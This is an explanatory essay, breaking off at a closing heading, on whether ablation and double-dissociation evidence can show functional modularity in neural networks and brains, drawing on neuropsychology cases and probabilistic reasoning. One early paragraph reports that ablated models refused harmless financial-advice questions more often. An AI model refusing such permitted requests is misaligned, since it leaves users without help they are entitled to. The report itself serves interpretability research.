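# Can dissociation evidence establish functional modularity inside neural networks?

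## Lesions, dissociations and what "modular" can mean

A system is functionally modular if its parts do different jobs more or less independently. The idea comes from the study of the mind and brain, and researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, including large language models. A common test is to remove part of a network and see which abilities fail. If removing one part harms ability A but not B, and removing a different part harms B but not A, researchers often conclude that the network has separate mechanisms for the two abilities. Psychologists who study brain damage have argued for decades about when that conclusion follows.

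The inference matters for AI safety because a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model needs to know what else the model will lose. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), deleting a selected set of connections sharply reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests but largely preserved their general abilities. The altered models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often.

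In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 46 tasks, and two kinds of task from that set can illustrate the reasoning. In the grammar task, the model should continue "the keys" with "are" and not "is". In the physics task, it should work out whether a surface reflects or absorbs sunlight. Suppose a researcher picks out a part P that seems important for grammar and a part Q that seems important for physics, removes them one at a time, and tests the model on both tasks. The intact model scores 90% on each. The table gives three possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

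| Outcome | Part removed | Grammar score (%) | Physics score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dissociation | P | 60 | 62 |
| No dissociation | Q | 58 | 60 |
| Single dissociation | P | 55 | 89 |
| Single dissociation | Q | 30 | 58 |
| Double dissociation | P | 55 | 89 |
| Double dissociation | Q | 88 | 52 |

With no dissociation, removing either P or Q lowers scores on both tasks by about thirty points, so there is no evidence that P and Q have different functions. In the single dissociation, removing P harms grammar and barely affects physics, but removing Q harms both. In the double dissociation, each removal harms a different task and spares the other.

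Han and colleagues saw something close to a double dissociation in their models' written output. After they disabled the elements most important for language tasks, the models still reasoned mostly correctly but made errors of syntax and word form. After they disabled the elements most important for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

### Neural networks and ablation

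A neural network is made of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number, its activation. If a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and 1, the sum is 7. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. In an ordinary network, nobody assigns functions to particular units, so any division of labour has to develop during training.

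A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks process the information at each position with ordinary units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream, the shared channel that connects these components. Every head and block reads from it and adds its output to it, so any component can influence any later one.

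A lesion is damage to part of a brain, or the deliberate removal or corruption of part of an artificial system. An ablation is a lesion that a researcher makes in an artificial network, either by deleting weights or by overwriting activations. In the example above, deleting the weight of 3 leaves the unit with a sum of 1, so the unit still works. Overwriting its activation with zero means that it sends zero downstream, whatever its inputs. Unlike deleting a weight, overwriting an activation leaves the network's weights unchanged and interferes with the network only while it is running.

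Overwriting also requires a replacement value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents ablation as the counterpart of a lesion in neuroscience, lists the usual options: zero, the average activation over many inputs, the original value plus random noise, or the unit's value on a different input. Han and colleagues used activations from a slightly altered version of the same problem. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) used zeros. Ablating the same units with different replacement values can give different results.

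Ablating a part of a network tests whether the part is necessary for a task, not whether it is sufficient to do the task alone. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, make this distinction and test sufficiency by ablating everything outside the part and checking that the behaviour survives. Even a negative result about necessity needs care, because networks tend to show what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as damage grows. A network may therefore use a part for a task and still perform the task after losing some of that part.

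### Single and double dissociations, and tables of many tasks

A single dissociation is a lesion that impairs task A and spares task B. It is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because A may simply be harder. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Such a patient probably does not have a separate system for rare words. Similarly, in the table's invented single dissociation, grammar may just be more fragile than physics, since it suffers more under both ablations.

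In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, and another impairs B but spares A. This rules out the simplest explanation based on difficulty, that one of the tasks is always easier to disrupt. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, also required the two lesions to be in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who use brain damage to study the structure of the mind, later dropped that condition. In an artificial network, the researcher always knows where the lesion is.

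It is hard to show that a lesion spares a function. In 2003 the psychologist Sternberg, in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, pointed out that a statistical test may miss an effect merely because the data are noisy, and asked for a measure of precision with every claim of no effect. Li and Subramani measured each accuracy on 200 questions, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly four percentage points either way when accuracy is 90%. A measured drop of two points could therefore reflect no real drop, or one several points larger.

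With more than two tasks, the two-by-two table becomes a cross-task ablation matrix. Its rows are the tasks used to choose the ablated part, its columns are the tasks tested, and its cells are the losses in performance. For the invented double dissociation, the grammar row is 35 and 1, and the physics row is 2 and 38. The diagonal cells show the intended damage, and the rest show off-target damage to other tasks. Han and colleagues filled in a matrix for all 46 tasks, which has 2,070 cells off the diagonal. Armstrong and colleagues built smaller ones, including one for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Removing any large set of units does some harm, so they subtracted the loss from removing the same number of units at random.

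Li and Subramani summarise each column of such a matrix with a specificity gap:

gap for task A = (loss on A from ablating A's own part) − (average loss on A from ablating the other tasks' parts)

For the invented double dissociation, the gap is 33 points for grammar and 37 for physics. In the invented single dissociation, ablating Q lowers grammar performance by 60 points, nearly twice as much as it lowers physics performance, even though the 31-point gap for physics makes Q look specific to physics. Claiming that Q is a physics part therefore requires reading along the row as well as down the columns.

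### Three claims a dissociation may support

The claim that a dissociation reveals "separate mechanisms" can mean three things. The weakest is selective dependence: task A depends on a given part more than task B does. A stronger claim is that A and B have separate parts, meaning that they rely on largely non-overlapping parts of the network at some stated level of description. The strongest is that they involve separate computations, meaning that the parts perform different operations and each works largely without the other. The scores do not logically entail any of these claims once the claim extends beyond the ablations actually made. Davies describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, which leaves open the possibility that a better explanation exists.

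Two tasks can show selective dependence without using separate parts. Davies imagines a system with two modules, M1 and M2, each of which serves both tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grammar fails once M1 loses a fifth of its units but tolerates the loss of half of M2, and that the reverse is true of physics. Removing 30% of M1 then stops grammar and spares physics, while removing 30% of M2 does the opposite. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the tasks share both modules. Removing either module completely would stop both tasks, so partial ablations alone can wrongly suggest that the tasks use separate modules.

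The psychologist Chater gave an everyday example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003). One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse pattern. The two digestive processes differ in some small chemical detail and share nearly all the rest, so the allergies do not show that people digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems. Similarly, two tasks in a network might each use 1,000 units and have 990 of them in common. Deleting the ten units used only for one task could stop that task and leave the other untouched, even though 98% of all the units involved serve both.

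Chater also describes a case in which two tasks depend on different body parts only after damage. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write while sitting on a chair. The double dissociation comes entirely from the difference in back-up strategies. It shows which injuries leave each task possible, but it is a poor guide to how a healthy person does either task.

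Separate parts do not guarantee separate computations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They then froze the weights and, for each addition, searched for a small subset of weights that could still do it. In a feedforward network, in which signals pass through the layers once, deleting the subset for the first addition reduced accuracy to 20% on that addition but left it at 94% on the second. Deleting the subset for the second addition left 92% on the first and 21% on the second. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, the first deletion left 2% and 100%, and the second left 99% and 2%. Few experiments on real brains or real language models could produce a cleaner double dissociation, yet both subsets did the same computation.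 The network had learned two adders, although the researchers had designed the task to encourage it to reuse one.

Davies takes a biological parallel from Shallice. One patient may be blind to objects 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but see well at 9 degrees, while another has the reverse problem. Different cells serve the two positions, but it would be odd to call the two groups of cells different subsystems.

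Showing that the computations differ requires evidence about the steps within a task, which tests on whole tasks do not supply. Sternberg gives the example of an experiment in which people felt patterns of raised dots and judged either their roughness or their spacing. Magnetic stimulation of the brain's touch area disturbed judgements of roughness but hardly affected judgements of spacing. Stimulation of the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, did the opposite. However, each judgement plausibly involves moving the fingers, forming a percept, extracting the relevant property and turning it into a number. The double dissociation implies that at least one of these steps depends on different regions in the two tasks, but it does not show which one. Under Sternberg's own criterion, separate modifiability, two processes within a task are modules if and only if each can be changed independently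 of the other.

Visibly divided wiring does not establish functional modularity either. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained networks made of two densely connected halves, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The task could be solved if one half passed the other only whether its digit was odd or even. Even so, the halves showed little or no specialisation in their own digits when just under a fifth of the possible connections between the halves were present. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise clearly only when that share fell below 1%.

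### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set a much stricter standard in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter, fixed neural wiring and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A system counts as a module if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes one mark, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its current input and the information it stores itself. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's knowledge apparently does not reach the processes that produce the illusion.

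Encapsulation goes beyond all three claims above. An ablation shows what fails when a part is missing, whereas encapsulation concerns what information the part can use while it works. A group of units could be indispensable for grammar and useless for physics, and its activity could still vary with what the sentence says about physics. That would be unsurprising in a transformer, since every component reads from the same residual stream. Most cognitive neuropsychologists mean something looser by "module". Davies says they assume "somewhat independent" components, and he treats whether any of these are modules in Fodor's sense as a further question.

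### Which parts?

Anyone claiming that a network has separate parts has to specify what kind of part they mean. Whole layers are the coarsest choice, followed by attention heads and MLP blocks, then units, then single weights. If two tasks use different layers, they also use different units and weights, but they can share every layer and still use different units within each one. Csordás and colleagues note that tasks can even share a unit but drive it through different weights, in which case the unit does little more than carry signals. It is therefore easier for a claim of separateness to be true at a finer level.

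A less obvious kind of part is a subspace, which is a set of directions in a layer's activation space. This space has one axis for each unit in the layer, and the layer's response to an input is a point in it. The directions need not line up with individual units, and a subspace can also be defined in the similar space of weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network whose units all serve several functions may still keep those functions apart in different subspaces.

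Whether a model looks modular can depend on the level at which it is divided into parts. Li and Subramani ran cross-task ablations on five language models and six tasks, first on heads and MLP blocks and then on units. A model had between 234 and 1,188 of the larger components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 units. For the larger components, the specificity gap was only 0.7 points with one method of choosing the important parts and 5.4 points with another, so ablating a task's own components hurt performance on it little more than ablating another task's. For units, ablating a task's own set did far more damage than ablating another task's. But the units that recurred across at least half the examples of a task typically made up only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example, so a set of units could be specific to a task and still leave out most of what the model used to solve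 a given instance of it.

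## Evidence from patients with brain damage

Teuber used double dissociation to argue about which parts of the brain carry out which functions. From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists used it instead to work out what components the normal mind has. Their best-known cases concern memory and reading. Both arguments depend on assumptions about brains, only some of which apply to artificial networks.

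### Teuber's argument

Teuber began with the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies distinguishes two questions that this finding leaves open. The localisation question is whether visual discrimination depends only on the temporal lobes, and the dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination. The answers can differ, since a function might depend on a single region that also serves many other functions.

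The psychologist Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, described how damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, affected what rats remembered. Rats that had learned to choose by brightness lost the habit only after damage to the area striata, a visual region. Rats that had learned a maze lost that habit after destruction of the area striata or any other cortical area of equal size. Blinding trained rats did not affect the maze habit, so loss of sight could not explain why destroying the area striata abolished it. Destroying the area also abolished the habit in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze. The area striata thus had a specialised role in the brightness task and a general role in the maze task.

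Lashley also found that the effect of a lesion depends on the complexity of the task. Any lesion covering more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, whereas lesions of as much as 50% left a simpler maze habit unaffected. Monkeys with damage to the frontal or parietal lobes could still open several simple puzzle boxes, but not a box that combined the same latches. Lashley concluded that a lesion may limit the complex functions of an area without disturbing the simpler ones. A rat missing 30% of its cortex could therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one, which is a single dissociation, even if both habits used the same tissue.

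Teuber saw that this possibility undermined the obvious way to show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual. Suppose patient A has temporal damage, fails a visual task, and can still tell objects apart by touch. Perhaps temporal damage simply disrupts vision more easily than touch. Teuber's remedy was a second patient, B, with damage elsewhere and the reverse pattern. The argument then has four steps:

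1. A fails the visual task, so that task probably depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
2. B passes the visual task, so that area probably does not extend to the site of B's lesion.
3. B fails the touch task while passing the visual one, so touch is not always the more robust of the two. This makes it harder to explain A's success at touch by saying that touch is easier.
4. The better explanation of A's success is that touch does not depend on the site of A's lesion. The same reasoning with the patients exchanged suggests that touch depends on an area, including the site of B's lesion, that the visual task does not use.

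The conclusion covers only the two tasks tested. Teuber had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also help people to discriminate patterns of sound, so the lobes might have served hearing as well as vision. Each further task can rule out one more shared function, so a cross-task ablation matrix with many columns is more informative than a two-by-two table. Teuber also suggested that any large lesion may have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which depends on its size. Armstrong and colleagues controlled for the general effect in language models by subtracting the loss from removing an equal number of random units.

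### Long-term and short-term memory

In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory was hierarchical. Information entered a short-term store, which held a few items briefly, and could reach long-term memory only from there. In this model, long-term memory therefore required every process that short-term memory did, as well as additional ones.

The patient known as HM fitted this model. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial (inner) temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, and afterwards he could not form long-term memories of new events. On a digit span test, in which the patient repeats a list of digits read aloud, he managed six digits forwards and five backwards. A normal span is about seven. On the hierarchical model, HM had lost only the additional components that long-term memory requires.

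Patient KF did not fit the theory that new information reaches long-term memory only through the short-term store. After a head injury that damaged the left parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, KF could recall only the first of two digits and also did badly with letters and words. If the theory were right, KF should have had great difficulty learning anything, but KF learned pairs of words at a normal rate on a standard test of long-term memory. When the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible".

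Shallice and Warrington inferred that information can reach long-term memory without passing through a separate short-term store for spoken words. KF's case alone counted against the hierarchical model, which ruled out a poor memory span with normal long-term learning. HM had a normal span but poor long-term learning, which ruled out the explanation that span tests are simply harder than learning tests.

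A later patient, JB, had the same pattern as KF and helped to show what the damaged store holds. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) reports that JB had an operation on the left side of her brain at the age of 24. Afterwards, her span for spoken material was 3.4 digits and 2.5 letters or words, although her long-term verbal memory was normal. Her short-term memory for meaningful sounds was also normal, and she scored 90% on four-digit strings when she saw them instead of hearing them. The damaged component therefore seems to be narrower than short-term memory as a whole.

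However, the two kinds of memory are not fully independent. Iza and Konstenius note in *Theoretical Relevance of Neuropsychological Data for Connectionist Modelling* that patients like KF learn some information normally but have impaired long-term memory for the kind of information they cannot hold in the short term. The evidence supports the view that some material can enter long-term memory without passing through the damaged short-term store.

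### Reading aloud

The second pair of cases concerns English spelling. A regular word such as "mint" follows the usual correspondences between letters and sounds, while an irregular word such as "pint" breaks them. A non-word such as "slint" has no stored pronunciation, but people can still read it aloud. The dual-route model explains these abilities with a lexical route, which looks up the pronunciation of a known word, and a non-lexical route, which converts letters into sounds by general rules. The table shows what each route should achieve by itself.

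| Letter string | Lexical route alone | Non-lexical route alone |
|---|---|---|
| mint (regular word) | Correct | Correct |
| pint (irregular word) | Correct | Wrong, rhymes with "mint" |
| slint (non-word) | No pronunciation | Correct |

Patient KT, whom Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington described in 1986, read all the regular words in a test but only 47% of the irregular ones. This pattern is called surface dyslexia, and patients with it typically make the error predicted for "pint" in the table. Patient WB, whom Elaine Funnell described in 1983, read about 90% of words but almost no non-words, a pattern called phonological dyslexia. Supporters of the dual-route model infer that KT's injury mainly damaged the lexical route and WB's the non-lexical route.

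Neither patient is a perfect example. KT read 47% of irregular words correctly, which suggests that part of the lexical route survived, because a patient without one should get almost all of them wrong. WB read nine in ten familiar words, but a patient with an undamaged lexical route should be able to read nearly all of them.

The inference about reading also goes further than the one about memory, because it is about separate computations as well as separate parts. Most of the support for separate computations comes from an analysis of the tasks. Looking up a word cannot produce a pronunciation for a string the reader has never seen, and general rules give the wrong pronunciation for "pint". If those are the only two ways to read, people need both, and this argument does not depend on evidence from patients. The psychologist Mark Seidenberg rejected the premise that there are only two ways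 in 1988, citing a connectionist network that pronounced all types of words and non-words with a single mechanism. The scores of KT and WB alone cannot settle this disagreement, because they show that brain damage can affect irregular words and non-words separately, but not what operations the damaged parts performed.

### Assumptions behind the inference

Davies sets out three assumptions that cognitive neuropsychologists usually make when they reason from patients to the normal mind. The first is that the mind has somewhat independent components. The second, subtractivity, is that brain damage can impair or remove components but cannot add new ones, and that the undamaged components keep working as before as far as they can. The third, universality, is that all people without brain damage have the same components connected in the same way.

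The inference needs universality because HM and KF were different people. If their memories had been organised differently before their injuries, their scores could not be combined into one model. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, argues that this assumption is probably false, and gives a personal example. Goldberg, a native Russian speaker, moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired, Goldberg loses English words for household utensils but keeps abstract ones, and in Russian mostly loses abstract words such as scientific terms. If Goldberg had a stroke, a neuropsychologist might report a striking dissociation between concrete and abstract words that came entirely from Goldberg's personal history. Goldberg compares brain damage to a flood that submerges the valleys of an uneven landscape and spares the peaks.

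Under the subtractivity assumption, a patient can find a new way of doing a task, but only by using components that were already there. For example, someone who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left. The assumption fails if the brain reorganises itself after an injury, because the patient's remaining abilities may then depend on a system that healthy people do not have.

Paulesu and colleagues tested this possibility in JB. After her operation she had severe difficulty with language (aphasia), but she then largely recovered, so her brain might well have reorganised. They measured blood flow in her brain while she picked out written letters that rhymed with B, and again while she compared the shapes of unfamiliar characters. The rhyming task mainly activated Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that the same task activates in healthy people. They found no remaining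 function in the damaged region. JB's surviving skill therefore seems to have relied on a normal part of the system, as subtractivity requires.

That is one task in one patient, and recovery in other patients gives reason for doubt. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, cite the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's argument that patients can partly regain a function after a lesion, which suggests that an extended network can carry it out. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, likewise describes recovery as a reorganisation of networks that need not restore the pre-injury arrangement.

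In an artificial network, universality is the easiest of the three assumptions to satisfy. A researcher can ablate different parts of two identical copies of a trained model. The researcher also has the intact model's scores on every task, whereas neuropsychologists often lack a patient's scores from before the injury. This largely resolves Goldberg's worry about uneven abilities. Researchers need to test universality again when they extend the result to another model, including one of the same design trained from a different random starting point.

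Subtractivity holds only in part. Ablation without retraining adds no units or weights, so the network cannot develop a replacement for the missing part. But the remaining parts receive altered inputs and may behave differently, and later layers sometimes compensate for the missing part during the same run. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the rest of the network still works as it did before. If they retrain the model after the ablation, the remaining weights may change too.

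Cognitive neuropsychologists could adopt the working assumption that the mind has somewhat independent components and ask which ones it has. Whether artificial networks have such components is in dispute, so it would be circular to assume them when testing whether a network is modular.

Inferring modules from patients also assumes that different modules occupy different parts of the brain. The psychologist Max Coltheart pointed out that the mind could have functional modules without anatomical ones. Almost any injury would then damage many modules at once, and studying patients would never reveal them. Similarly, a neural network could keep two functions in different subspaces of the same units, and deleting those units would damage both. A failure to find a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence against modularity.

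### Proof or best explanation?

According to Teuber, "conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area requires double dissociation. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote of double dissociation's "logical insufficiency" in 1968, and in 1989 called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone criticized the method more harshly in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), using the reading patients as their main example. They argued that it presupposes the modularity it is meant to reveal. To find a damaged module, researchers look for "pure" cases, in which nothing else is wrong. But theorists disagree about which additional problems make a case impure, so the criteria for a pure case keep growing and the search never ends. Each new dissociation also prompts someone to propose another module.

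A supporter of the dual-route model can explain KT's 47% by saying that the injury destroyed only part of the lexical route, while a critic can say that there was no separate route to destroy. Ramminger and colleagues argue more generally that lesions rarely abolish a function completely, so the same patient can count as an impure case of modular damage or as evidence against modules.

Davies replied to critics of double dissociation that the inference from it to separate modules was never meant to be deductive. No explanatory theory in any science follows logically from the evidence for it, and researchers don't fault reaction-time data for failing to prove theories of the mind. A double dissociation only has to make separate modules a better explanation than the alternatives.

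This reply is a little generous about the history. Teuber did write of conclusive proof, and Shallice complained in 1988 that researchers had begun to treat such explanations "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". The reply's logic is right, but it answers only the charge of invalidity, not the complaint about pure cases, which concerns how researchers select their evidence. An inference to the best explanation also goes wrong if researchers set aside the patients who do not fit.

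The reply also makes everything depend on the rival explanations. Davies uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, to show how. For two theories, one with separate modules and one with a single system, it gives:

odds on separate modules after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a double dissociation if the modules are separate, divided by the probability of seeing one if there is a single system. The evidence favours separate modules only if this ratio is above one.

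Davies imagines a brain with two locations, left and right, and two patients whose lesions are equally likely to be in the same location or in different ones. Davies sets the chance of a double dissociation at 0.001 if a single system spread over the whole brain does both tasks. If there are two modules, both might be spread over the whole brain, and the chance is again 0.001. Alternatively, each module might have its own location. The chance is then 0.1 if the lesions are in different locations and zero if they are in the same one, which averages 0.05. Weighting the two layouts equally gives (0.001 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.0255, and a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favor of two modules.

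Now suppose scans show that the lesions are in different places. The probability under two modules rises to (0.001 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.0505, and the ratio to 50.5. Meeting Teuber's original requirement of different lesion sites therefore adds evidence, even for a theory purely about the mind. This supports *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology* (McGeer, 2007), which challenges the view that patients' behaviour alone can justify claims about modules. The gain disappears if the modules are as likely to have swapped places between the two patients as to be in the same places, which cannot happen between two copies of one artificial network.

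The likelihood ratio is high in this example because double dissociations are very rare under the single-system theory. Other rival theories make them more likely. If both tasks rely on the same two modules, like M1 and M2 above, partial damage can easily produce double dissociations. The likelihood ratio between that theory and separate modules might be close to one, so a double dissociation would hardly help to choose between them.

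Goldberg proposes another alternative to modularity, in which functions vary continuously across the cortex. In this theory, damage near a visual area mainly disrupts vision, damage near an area for touch mainly disrupts touch, and damage in between disrupts functions that combine the two. Two lesions at opposite ends could therefore produce a double dissociation even with no boundary between them. To distinguish this theory from a modular one, researchers would need patients with lesions in the middle, but a search for pure cases excludes those patients.

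The probability of separate modules also depends on prior evidence. If other findings had already made a single system a hundred times more probable than separate modules, a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favor of modules would still leave the single system about four times more probable.

The calculation also depends on how researchers find their cases. Goldberg complains that they ignore how many ordinary patients they sift through to find a few striking ones. In Davies's invented figures, 100 patients form 4,950 pairs. A single system would produce about five double dissociations among those pairs by chance, while two modules with separate locations would produce nearly 250. One published double dissociation is therefore compatible with either theory, but counting the double dissociations in an unselected group would easily distinguish them.

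Ablation studies face a stronger form of this problem, because the researcher deliberately looks for parts that matter to one task. In the earlier example, two tasks each use 1,000 units and share 990 of them. A random injury to ten units would almost never hit exactly the ten that only one task uses, but a search for units that matter to that task and not to the other is designed to find them. This makes a double dissociation likely even when the tasks share nearly everything, so finding one is much weaker evidence for separate parts.

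A modular theory must also rule out some possible observations. Goldberg objects that a theorist who adds a module for every new observation explains nothing, and likens the practice to ancient religions that invented a separate deity for every thing. Iza and Konstenius raise a similar problem for connectionist models. If a model can produce many different patterns when damaged, finding a patient with one of them gives the model little support unless competing models cannot produce that pattern.

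The dual-route model does fairly well by this standard. It predicts the kind of error that surface dyslexics make, and it cannot easily explain a patient who reads irregular words and non-words well but fails on regular words, since either route can read those. An older theory held that readers reach the meaning of a printed word only by first converting it into sound. This theory made an even riskier prediction, and a single patient was enough to damage it. Patient GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". GR had evidently grasped something of the meaning of "guilty" without getting any of its sounds right.

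Before computer models became common, psychologists mostly compared diagrams of boxes and arrows. Davies concedes that a diagram with a separate box for each task then had hardly any competition as an explanation of a double dissociation, because a diagram in which the tasks shared every box did not explain one. To develop rival explanations, psychologists had to work out in detail how a single damaged mechanism would behave.

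## Theoretical results on how one mechanism can produce a double dissociation

Psychologists have worked out what scores a single damaged mechanism can produce, in some cases by mathematical proof. The proofs rule out the simplest single mechanisms as explanations of a double dissociation, but they do not rule out several others.

### One resource, two amounts of damage

Suppose tasks A and B both draw on one resource, such as a single pool of working units, and losing some of it can lower a score but never raise it. Scores on the two tasks may still decline along different curves. In the invented figures below, A's score falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while B's changes little at first and then drops sharply.

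| Resource left (%) | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 70 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 |

A lightly damaged patient with 70% of the resource left scores 70 on task A and 95 on task B. A heavily damaged patient with 30% left scores 30 on A and 10 on B. The first patient does better on B than on A, and the second does better on A than on B, so a researcher who looks only at each patient's two scores will see a double dissociation. Shallice called patterns of this kind resource artefacts. The artefact is obvious when the researcher compares the two patients, because the lightly damaged patient scores higher on both tasks.

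Suppose tasks A and B depend on one shared resource, and losing that resource never raises a score. If patient 1 outscores patient 2 on A, patient 1 must have more of the resource left, and so must do at least as well as patient 2 on B. If patient 2 does better on B, one shared resource cannot explain the scores, whatever the shapes of the two curves. Davies, following Shallice, therefore concludes that the evidence must pass a stricter "crossover" test, in which each patient outscores the other on one task and both differences are statistically reliable.

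The invented ablation scores for grammar and physics illustrate the test. In the double dissociation, removing P left scores of 55 on grammar and 89 on physics, and removing Q left 88 and 52. This result passes because the model without P is worse than the model without Q at grammar but better at physics. In the single dissociation, removing P left the same scores, but removing Q left 30 and 58. The model without P is better on both tasks, so the two ablations may have done different amounts of damage to something both tasks need.

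Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends "classical" dissociations as one way to reduce artefacts. In these, the patient scores in the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that two classical dissociations can still fail the crossover test. Suppose normal scores start at 90. Patient 1 scores 91 on A and 70 on B, and patient 2 scores 89 on A and 99 on B. Each patient has one normal and one impaired score, but the two-point difference on A could be noise. If both patients' true score on A is 90, a single resource can explain the results. Patient 1 has less of it than patient 2, which lowers the score on B but not on A.

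Passing the crossover test rules out a single shared resource, but the tasks could still share two. In the earlier example, both tasks use both modules, M1 and M2, yet one task scores higher after M1 loses 30%, and the other scores higher after M2 does.

### Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association

The crossover argument applies to more than damage. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, extended it to any single quantity on which two tasks might depend. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, describe the set-up in two steps. First, an experimental condition, such as a particular lesion, sets the level of an underlying quantity p. The level of p then determines both scores:

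score on A = f(p)

score on B = g(p)

The functions f and g can have any shape as long as they are monotonic, meaning that neither changes direction as p increases. If both rise, plotting each condition's score on A against its score on B puts all the points on a single curve that never slopes downwards. No condition can then score higher than another on A but lower on B, which is what the crossover test checks.

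However, the researcher may not know that both functions rise. If A improves with p and B gets worse, a single quantity should produce a crossover. For example, a language model might estimate how dangerous each request is and refuse if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Task A is to refuse harmful requests, and task B is to answer harmless ones. The first two rows of this invented table differ only in the threshold.

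| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 | 60 |
| High threshold | 50 | 98 |
| Third version | 45 | 55 |

The low-threshold and high-threshold versions pass the crossover test even though they differ only in their threshold. The third version does worse than either of them on both tasks. Moving the threshold cannot explain this, because the threshold would have to be above the high one to produce the third version's refusal rate and below the low one to produce its answering rate. Something else must have changed, such as how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

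The three rows form what Dunn and Kirsner call a reversed association, in which two scores move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. The pairs can share a condition, so three conditions are enough. If f and g are monotonic, the scores either always move together or always move in opposite directions, so a single quantity cannot produce both patterns.

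A reversed association is stronger evidence than a double dissociation because it rules out a single underlying quantity whether that quantity affects the two tasks in the same direction or in opposite directions. A crossover double dissociation rules it out only if the directions are the same. Dunn and Kirsner also point out that the logic of dissociation assumes a manipulation can affect one task and leave the other alone, an assumption they believe most psychologists would reject. A reversed association requires only differences between conditions, so researchers don't have to prove that a lesion left a task unaffected.

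Ablation studies can easily produce a reversed association, since it requires only a clear crossover and one lesion that harms both tasks. Suppose the intact model scores 90 on both grammar and physics, and removing some random units lowers those scores to 80 and 78. If removing P and removing Q separately also give the crossover above, the four conditions form a reversed association.

Psychologists now test for such patterns with state-trace analysis, which checks statistically whether all the points on the graph could lie on one monotonic curve. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied it to published experiments on healthy people. In one experiment, participants judged whether arguments were valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, logic affected their judgements less and the believability of the conclusion affected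 them more. The original researchers inferred a fast process based on belief and a slow one based on logic. But when Stephens and colleagues plotted the judgements made under pressure against those made without it, the four kinds of argument fell very close to a single rising curve, so one quantity, such as how strong each argument seemed, could explain the result.

They repeated the exercise for nine papers on reasoning and 28 on how people learn categories, all of which supporters of two-process theories had cited as important evidence. Much of the evidence from the reasoning papers disappeared, as did most of the evidence from the category-learning papers. These results were influential, so the problem affects more than badly chosen examples.

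### Two quantities need not mean two modules

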